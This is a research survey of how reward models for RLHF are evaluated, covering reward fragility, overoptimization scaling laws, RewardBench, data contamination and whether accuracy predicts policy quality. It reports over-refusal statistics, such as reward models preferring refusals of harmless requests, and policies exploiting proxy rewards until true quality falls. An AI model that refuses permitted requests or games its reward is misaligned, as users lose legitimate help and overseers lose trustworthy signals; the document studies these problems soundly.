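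*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied this failure in rewards learned from comparisons. The researchers froze the learned reward, trained a new agent from a random starting point, and measured how much true reward it earned. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had run a similar check on Atari games in 2018, but devoted only half a page to it.

McKinney and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. More training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. The likely reason is that a well-trained agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns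 little about how to get from bad running to good.

They also tried a small world with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the other room and sometimes gave very high scores to places in it. New agents found those places, and many earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The averaging barely affected the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the benefit.

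These were simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues cautioned that the same remedies might not work at a larger scale. The long-training effect also did not appear clearly in the two-room world. The test is still relevant to language models, because a team that updates its reward model on the latest policy's answers may later use it to train a new policy whose answers start out much worse.

### Ranking gambles

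The distances require a true reward, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaced with a person's ranking. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau, the measure that Joachims used for search results, with an adjustment for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the reward and the person, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the coefficient is pairwise accuracy on a different scale.

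The more important change is that people can rank gambles as well as single outcomes. Suppose a self-driving car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These three are in the right order. But a car that completes 90% of its trips safely and crashes on the other 10% earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it scores higher than a parked car, though most people would rank it lower. With this gamble included, one of the six pairs is wrong and the coefficient is 0.67. Correcting that pair requires a crash penalty of more than 90. Comparisons between gambles can therefore reveal that a reward is the wrong size, even though people judge only which option is better.

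Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a simple grid world. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so the labels were perfect.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study, in which 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if not. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain.

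The 2026 paper also turned the coefficient into a training loss, called Soft-TAC. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing with the size of a mistake, but Soft-TAC caps each pair's loss at 2, so a few pairs that the model cannot fit have less influence. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, agents trained with Soft-TAC rewards averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for agents trained with Bradley-Terry rewards. But on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two losses produced agents with similar returns of 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 of agents trained on the true reward.

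### Optimization curves for language models

Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries get worse under heavy optimization, but measuring the effect precisely would have required a huge number of human labels. Language models have no built-in reward. Gleave and colleagues had suggested that benchmark designers could instead train a reward model on a large set of human data and treat its scores as the true reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI took a similar approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

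Gao and his co-authors therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

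They measured this movement by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n.

The gain in gold reward over the starting policy fitted two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

For best-of-n, α is the gold reward gained per unit of distance at the start, and β determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the peak gain is 1.00, when n is about 150. The gain falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

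The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's scores. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted the data or extrapolated less well.

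These curves are averages, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 candidates, it scored a description of a tornado highest. That answer had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34.

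### What changed the curves

Larger proxies reached higher gold rewards and were more robust. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew.

More data also helped, but only after about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times barely reduced the loss, from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

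One result gives some support to tests on held-out pairs. Gao and his co-authors suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whether that loss came from their size or their data, and found weak evidence for this using best-of-1,000. But they compared the proxies by loss, which, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of score gaps. The proxies also all learned from the same gold reward by the same method, while reward models from different developers vary in many more ways.

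A policy with 6 billion parameters started better and gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in that plot.

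The fall in gold reward also shows that the proxies had errors other than independent random noise. If a proxy's score were the gold reward plus such noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real on average. More optimization would therefore never make answers worse on average. The researchers thought the decline came mainly from optimization producing answers unlike those in the training data.

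They also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting new labels during training. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each round sum to d. The researchers did not test the prediction.

The biggest limitation is that the gold reward comes from another reward model. Similar reward models agreed with labellers only about 70% of the time, and the gold and proxy models were all based on GPT-3, so they may have shared blind spots. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but doesn't measure the gap between the gold model and what people want.

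*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the formulas and the method to algorithms that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from these algorithms, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's judgments served as the gold standard. Penalising long answers did not prevent overoptimization.

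In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. To estimate policy regret, they divided the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself. They could then compare accuracy with the results of training across many reward models.

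### What an RLHF team would need

| Measure | What it requires | Main obstacle in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A true reward and a broad sample of behaviour | People supply labels, not a true reward |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of the environment | The same |
| STARC | A true reward and access to the environment | The same |
| Retraining test | New training runs and a way to judge the results | Cost |
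| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A person's ranking of varied behaviour, ideally with gambles | Labellers usually compare single answers |
| Optimization curves | A gold reward and many optimized policies | The gold reward is only a stand-in for people |

A team could use a large reward model as the true reward, but coverage would remain a problem. The highest-scoring policy always gives the top-scoring answer to a prompt. If that answer turns up once in a million samples, K in EPIC's bound is at least a million. To guarantee a regret of less than a tenth of the size of the rewards, the EPIC distance would have to be below about six billionths.

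Retraining avoids this problem but takes a lot of compute. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 new agents for each setting of their running robot. Stiennon and colleagues needed 320 GPU-days to train one summarization policy, so 50 such runs would take about 44 years on a single GPU. A team can manage with fewer runs, or use best-of-n, which requires no policy training.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues described two common ways to evaluate reward models in RLHF: testing the trained policy and calculating accuracy on a fixed dataset. They did not list EPIC, STARC or retraining from scratch among them. They also did not count published papers, so their description doesn't establish how often RLHF researchers report these measures. Work on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was also limited to games and simulated robots, and the 2025 paper explicitly excluded language models.

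## 2024: RewardBench and the first public leaderboards

Until 2024, RLHF teams that judged reward models by accuracy had no common set of pairs to test them on. On March 20, 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released one, along with code for running the test and a public leaderboard. Ai2 announced the release in *RewardBench* (2024).

### Borrowed test sets

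*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the leaderboard, reports that before the leaderboard, developers usually tested a new reward model on held-out comparisons from earlier RLHF projects. These included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, and Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on votes for Reddit comments.

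Labellers had disagreed so often on the Anthropic and OpenAI data that accuracy was limited to between 60% and 70%. Newer collections of training pairs, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, had no test sets.

The old test sets also favoured reward models that had been trained on data from the same sources. UltraRM-13B, whose training data included the training portions of several of these sets, averaged 77.2% on the test portions. Starling-RM-34B had not trained on them and averaged 71.4%, but it beat UltraRM-13B on every section of the new benchmark.

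In their 2023 history of RLHF, Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick had criticised overall agreement rates and called for separate tests of different abilities. They and their RewardBench co-authors organised the benchmark into such tests.

### 2,985 pairs

Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one answer was better for a reason someone could check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer. A good reward model should get every pair right. They mostly reused prompts and answers from existing tests of language models and checked the pairs by hand.

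| Section | Pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Written by a strong chatbot, or highly rated | Written by a weaker chatbot, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instructions | Looks similar but is slightly worse or off the subject |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request (490 pairs) or answers a harmless one (250) | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct math (447 pairs) or code (984) | Wrong math or code with a bug |

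The Chat pairs come from AlpacaEval and MT Bench, two tests of chatbots. In the 100 easiest pairs, the preferred answer is from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one is from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Most of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test that other researchers had designed to fool AI judges. In 134 of them, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different instruction.

The researchers chose the Safety section's harmless requests for words that might trigger a refusal, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. The code pairs cover 164 problems in each of six programming languages.

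The researchers also tried to stop reward models from succeeding by simply choosing the longer answer. They say they designed the benchmark so that preferred answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. But in two AlpacaEval subsets, which make up 195 of the 358 Chat pairs, the preferred answer is on average at least three times as long.

### From pairs to a single score

A section's score is the reward model's pairwise accuracy on it, except that math and code each count for half of Reasoning. The final score is the average of the section scores. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, got 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety and 97.3 on Reasoning, for an average of 90.8.

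The benchmark originally had a fifth section, Prior Sets, made up of the old test sets. The leaderboard's maintainers gave it half weight so that developers would gain less by training on the public data that came with those sets. ArmoRM scores 89.0 with this weighting. Later papers usually leave the section out, as do the final scores below unless stated otherwise.

Because the sections differ in size, some pairs count for much more than others. One more correct answer in Chat adds 0.070 points to the final score, compared with 0.013 in code. Small leads are also weak evidence that one model is better. Lambert and colleagues gave no error bars, but a reward model's score of about 93 could vary by roughly one point either way depending on which pairs happened to be in the test. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both are tested on the same pairs.

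### Reward models, policies and AI judges in one table

A leaderboard limited to ordinary reward models would have been short. Many developers had stopped training them and were using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. A DPO policy writes answers and has no separate output for a score, but its probabilities imply one:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ) + β log Z(x).

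As before, π is the trained policy and π₀ is the policy before training. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels out. β is a positive constant, so it doesn't change which score is higher. The winner is therefore the answer whose probability has grown by the larger factor. If training made answer A eight times as likely and answer B twice as likely, A wins, even if B is still more probable.

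The starting policy is essential to this calculation. When Lambert and colleagues left it out and compared only the trained policy's probabilities, the scores of 14 models fell by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but incorrect starting policy lowered accuracy to about chance.

A few other models, such as PairRM, read both answers together, and RewardBench tested them that way. The benchmark initially left prompted AI judges off its leaderboard because each needs its own prompt and more computation, but soon added them. By June 2024, ArmoRM had scored 90.8, ahead of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (88.1) and GPT-4 (85.9) used as judges.

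### The first results

Starling-RM-34B led the RewardBench paper's main table with a score of 81.5, which counts Prior Sets as a full fifth section. DPO models took 15 of the top 20 places.

The best reward models already had near-perfect scores on the Chat section, but not on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-7B scored 98.0 on Chat and 43.5 on Chat Hard, which is worse than guessing. On one group of 92 Chat Hard pairs, it scored the off-topic answer higher about three times out of four.

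The choice of test set also determined which kind of model scored higher. On Prior Sets, the 15 DPO models in the top 20 scored between 41.2 and 55.5, while the five ordinary reward models scored between 64.6 and 77.2. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a DPO model, had the highest Chat Hard score of the 20 but one of the lowest Prior Sets scores.

The Safety section exposed two opposite faults that the final score alone did not show. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time on one set of requests that a chatbot should decline, but it preferred the helpful reply to harmless requests only 41.6% of the time. UltraRM-13B preferred the helpful reply to harmless requests 94.8% of the time, but it preferred the refusal of dangerous requests only 18% of the time.

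### From 84 to 98

| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First results, 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 |
| June 2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 |
| October 2024, after retraining | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 |
| Before July 2025 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 |

The leading model's error rate fell from 16% to 2.2% in about 16 months. Most of the early improvement came from Chat Hard, a section of 456 pairs taken mostly from a single earlier test. By October 2024, the leader's final score was 9.8 points higher than the first leader's, and 8.1 of those points came from Chat Hard, where scores rose from 59.0 to 91.4.

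### Building for the leaderboard

Skywork AI, a Chinese company, made the model that led RewardBench in October 2024. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe how they selected about 80,000 training pairs from public datasets. In one dataset, the rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors. In another, the preferred answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. Language models wrote the prompts and answers in a third, and 64% of the pairs selected from it concern math or code.

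These sources closely match RewardBench's Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning sections. The researchers say they were targeting abilities that RLHF aims to improve, and RewardBench covers the same abilities, so the match does not prove that they chose data to suit the test. Still, the same base model scored much higher on RewardBench when trained on their 80,000 pairs (93.8 overall and 91.4 on Chat Hard) than when trained on a general collection of 700,000 pairs (88.1 and 71.7).

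They also used RewardBench to choose among eight training losses. The Bradley-Terry loss scored highest with 93.8, followed by two variants with 93.7 and 93.6, and they concluded that it was the best. Gaps that small are well within the margin of error. Choosing a method by its test score also means the test no longer measures that method fairly, because the winner's score is partly luck.

After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues filtered the data further and reached 96.8. They did not release the new version, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a reward model that would be more useful in RLHF.

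### The overlap with Skywork's data

That autumn, the RewardBench team told Skywork that its training data contained prompts from the benchmark. Nathan Lambert set out the findings in a note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. He considered the overlap unintentional.

The prompts came from a dataset made with Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat template and lets it fill in a plausible user message. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained it on some of the prompts in RewardBench, and that it reproduced them when generating new ones. Some of RewardBench's prompts had originally come from popular training sets.

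Lambert searched for runs of at least seven words that appeared in both RewardBench's prompts and Skywork's. Of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, 673 (23%) shared such a run. They included more than half of the math problems, but only 41 of the 456 Chat Hard prompts, where Skywork's lead was largest. The search did not compare answers, so it did not show that Skywork had trained on RewardBench's labels.

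Skywork removed the matching pairs from the Magpie dataset, which left about 77,000, and retrained both of its models.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Scores rose slightly after the overlapping pairs were removed. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, they should have fallen. About 460 RewardBench prompts still shared a run of words with the cleaned data, but removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggested that scores rose because the deleted pairs had expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's labels. The increases are small enough to be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the overlap did not explain Skywork's lead.

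The maintainers added a warning to the leaderboard beside models known to have trained on Skywork's original data. Other datasets also overlapped with RewardBench. The collection of 700,000 pairs, which other developers also used, matched 800 RewardBench prompts, and Nectar matched 381.

### Whether the gains were general

A reward model can be tuned to a benchmark without training on its prompts. If that happens, its score should rise more on that benchmark than on others. Skywork's own researchers looked for this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) by comparing the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their results on newer benchmarks. Scores were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on the newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes worsened and sometimes barely changed.

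By their figures, GPT-4o, used as an AI judge, scored 86.7 on RewardBench, 7.6 points below Skywork's retrained 27-billion-parameter model. But on six other benchmarks, GPT-4o averaged 67.7 and the Skywork model 67.4.

Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or trained on very similar data. They described progress in open reward models as stagnant since September 2024. Developers had converged on a recipe, largely Skywork's, that did well on the leaderboard.

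*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor by some of the same researchers, reported another possible sign of tuning. Scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for existing reward models than for models the researchers had trained themselves. They suggested that this might reflect "metric capture" in the first version, meaning that outside developers may have tuned their models to the original test. The difference could also have arisen because the researchers trained their own models in one controlled setup, and models with more in common may have more consistent scores.

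The jump to 97.8 in July 2025 drew more direct suspicion. Skywork had trained the new model on 40 million unreleased pairs. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found it implausible that one model could improve so much on seven benchmarks at once, and ran a test using one of the seven, JudgeBench. Its 154 general-knowledge questions include an instruction for the answering model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is correct. The new Skywork model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points.

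This suggests that the new model had learned something about the format of JudgeBench, but it does not show how or test RewardBench itself. Wang wrote that the model had "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmarks. Wang also worried about incentives, because developers who publish their training data can be caught gaming a benchmark, while those who publish only the finished model probably won't be. Wang proposed labelling models by how open they are and keeping some test data private.

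Developers still report RewardBench scores. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge partly on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. They reported that it outperformed all open reward models on average across RewardBench and another benchmark, RM-Bench. Their largest judge scored 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench, but the comparison left out Skywork's second series, in which a model of the same size had already scored 93.7 and 82.6.

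The leaderboard therefore influenced how developers selected data, compared methods and presented results. It is harder to say whether they would have built different reward models without it. Skywork's data might have become popular anyway, because it was small, public and effective.

### Why accuracy became the default

Researchers gave some of their reasons in print. The Llama 2 team had argued that ranking two answers is an unambiguous task. Malik and colleagues wrote that a good benchmark should save researchers from running full experiments on the trained policy. Testing a reward model on RewardBench took about 12 hours on one GPU, while training one of the early summarization policies took 320 GPU-days. Lambert and colleagues said they wanted a common framework for different kinds of reward models and a single score for each.

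Other advantages probably mattered too, although this is an inference from how the measure works, not something its users have said. For example, developers already train reward models on comparisons, so they can calculate accuracy on comparisons held back from training, with no new labels or equipment.

Accuracy also works for any system that can pick the better of two answers. Lambert and colleagues found that reward models' scores had very different ranges and distributions, and only some were centred on zero. A measure based on the size of score gaps would have required putting all the models' scores on a common scale, and it would have excluded AI judges that only name the better answer.

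Accuracy was also familiar, because machine learning researchers have long compared systems by the percentage of labelled examples they classify correctly. Lambert and colleagues called ordinary reward models classifiers and treated each pair as a right-or-wrong classification. Readers could understand the leaderboard without knowing anything about RLHF. Once the leaderboard was popular, researchers with a new reward model also had a reason to report the same metric as everyone else.

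Of all these reasons, only the saving in cost depends on accuracy predicting the results of training.

### What the benchmark's authors left open

Lambert and colleagues listed whether and how RewardBench scores correlate with the results of training as an unresolved question, and called answering it "a crucial next step". They thought a reward model should first agree with carefully chosen pairs, and researchers could then find out which models were best for RLHF. They also said that future work should identify what distribution of scores is practical for reinforcement learning.

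The researchers also acknowledged weaknesses in the pairs. Most of the labels came from partly automatic methods followed by a manual check, rather than from people comparing the two answers. The format of some pairs, particularly in Reasoning, might reveal the label. In the math pairs, for example, the preferred answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a language model's mistake, so a reward model could score well by recognising the style of the reference solutions. The researchers also warned that some reward models might have trained on AlpacaEval or MT Bench data.

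The Safety section is also based on the assumption that the reward model itself should favour refusals. Some developers use a separate program to block harmful answers, and Lambert and colleagues noted that the section may be unfair to reward models designed for such systems. A low score could be acceptable if the other program blocks those answers reliably, but a developer could confirm this only by testing the whole system.

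## 2024: accuracy tested against the policies it was meant to predict

In 2024, several research groups trained policies with different reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. Accuracy often helped predict which policies would be better, but the most accurate reward model could still produce a worse policy than a less accurate one. Most groups compared ten reward models or fewer, because they had to train a separate policy for each one.

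### A reversed order

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) came across the problem in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* while studying whether a language model could replace human labellers. They had PaLM 2 Large, one of the company's language models, choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a much smaller policy.

One experiment changed only the instructions to the AI labeller. With a short prompt, the labeller just chose the better summary. With a detailed prompt, it received a definition of a good summary and had to write an explanation before choosing. Labels from the detailed prompt matched human choices slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate on held-out human comparisons (74.2%) than the one trained on labels from the short prompt (77.9%).

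People preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy is correlated with a reward model's usefulness but may not reflect it accurately. They also warned that two policies are too few to generalize from.

Their other experiments on summaries allow a wider comparison.

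| Source of training labels | Reward model accuracy | Trained policy preferred to starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 79.3% | 73% |
| PaLM 2 Large, short prompt | 77.9% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt | 74.2% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small, detailed prompt | 66.4% | 68% |

The least accurate reward model trailed the most accurate by 13 points, but its policy's win rate was 5 points lower. Small gaps in the last column mean little, because the detailed prompt's policy won 71% of comparisons in the main experiment and 67% in the experiment on prompts.

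The largest reversal came in conversations about harmful topics. The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% versus 69.7%), but its policy gave harmless replies less often (76% versus 88% of the time). This may be partly because the human labels used for training and testing came from the same dataset, which gives a reward model trained on them an advantage in the test. The shared dataset can't explain the result for the two prompts, because neither of those reward models was trained on human labels.

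### Four reward models and eleven benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), including several of RewardBench's developers, compared reward models more deliberately in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of UltraFeedback and other datasets. They scored each reward model on RewardBench and used the model to pick the best of 16 answers from a 13-billion-parameter policy. They also trained the policy against each reward model with PPO and tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

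| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | PPO, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

(The two averages are not comparable with each other, because the best-of-16 test used only the benchmarks that require long answers.)

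The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst PPO policy, and the one with the lowest score produced the second best. Best-of-16 was better at identifying the reward model that produced the best policy, but it also ranked the one that produced the second best last.

The starting policy averaged 56.8, and PPO added between 4.8 and 6.0 points whichever reward model it used. The reward models' RewardBench scores differed by almost 19 points, but the averages of the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2. The order of the four policies is uncertain because these gaps are small and there is only one result for each reward model. It is safer to conclude that a large gain on RewardBench brought little or no overall gain in the policy.

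The choice of training prompts may have contributed, because a reward model's skill at mathematics is of little use to a policy that sees few mathematics problems during training. The PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback, so they resembled the training data of the reward models trained only on that dataset. When Ivison and colleagues switched to prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70-billion-parameter reward models brought large gains, and the best policy's GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on prompts from outside its training data.

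The result also depends on which benchmark is used. When the researchers trained policies for longer, scores kept rising on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, but fell on GSM8K and on a test of following precise instructions.

### The "accuracy paradox"

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of about 5,300 ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. Their policies were three sizes of T5, an older family of Google language models, and the largest had fewer than a billion parameters.

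"The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF" tested separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, each saved at many stages of training. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. The study then used these versions to train policies with PPO, and three other reward models, one for each quality, scored the results. On all three qualities and for all three sizes of policy, the policies that scored highest had been trained with reward models of intermediate accuracy.

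Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models overfit and that moderately accurate ones give feedback better suited to the task. But their measurements show no consistent pattern. The reward model that trained the best small policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness.

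Chance could produce much the same paradox. If researchers compared ten reward models and the choice among them made no difference, random variation between training runs would put the most accurate one first only 10% of the time. One of the eight models with intermediate accuracy would come first 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so their results do not show how much repeated runs would differ.

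The judges were also imperfect, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, barely higher than those of the best reward models in the experiment. The researchers describe accuracy here as binary classification accuracy, and it was mostly not pairwise. For relevance and factuality, the policy received a fixed reward or penalty depending on the verdict.

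Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their experiment gives reason not to assume that the most accurate reward model will always train the best policy. But it is weak evidence that developers should prefer moderate accuracy, and in larger experiments, policies tended to improve as accuracy rose.

### Ten reward models take turns as the truth

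One of these was the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used ten reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels. Each served in turn as the gold reward, giving 90 combinations of a gold model and a proxy. All ten started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained on the same 112,400 pairs, apart from a set-aside portion. The flips overlapped, so training sets with 10% and 25% of their labels flipped would disagree on 15% of pairs.

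The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench's answer pairs, counting a proxy as correct when it preferred the same answer as the gold model. They then used RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts to optimize the policy. For best-of-n, they generated 1,280 answers to each prompt, which required about 35 million scores. For PPO, they trained a policy against each reward model without a KL penalty.

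They measured the result by the normalized drop ratio:

ratio = (gold reward with the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward with the gold model − starting gold reward).

Suppose the starting policy has a gold reward of 1.0. Optimizing the gold model raises it to 3.0, and optimizing the proxy raises it to 2.2. The ratio is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, so using the proxy loses 40% of the possible gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better.

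| How accuracy related to the ratio | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.656 means that the more accurate of two reward models also gave the better result in 83% of pairs. For PPO, the figure was 73%.

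The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine proxy reward models. The choice scores 1 if it gives the best result, 1/2 if the second best, 1/3 if the third best, and so on. Picking a proxy at random would score 0.31 on average. Picking the most accurate one scored 0.517 for PPO, about the same as coming second every time.

Wen and colleagues expected accuracy to be more closely related to policy performance under best-of-n than under PPO, because they describe best-of-n as a more local and stable form of optimization. Best-of-n chooses among answers sampled from the starting policy, while PPO can change the policy so much that it gives very different answers.

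Reward models with similar accuracy also behaved differently as optimization increased. When the researchers used the reward model trained on unflipped labels as gold, the gold reward hardly fell, however hard they optimized against the proxies. When they used the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. If the proxies' errors had been only independent random noise, accuracy should have predicted these outcomes much better.

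### Changing the test set

The main experiment used the same prompts to measure accuracy and to optimize the policy, but developers rarely know exactly what users will ask. Wen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts, or replace them with new prompts of the same kind. Paraphrasing had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n, but for PPO the Spearman correlation fell steadily as the share of changed prompts grew.

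Measuring accuracy on the same category of prompts as the results it was meant to predict helped only with best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted those PPO results better, at 0.31. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all change the same policy.

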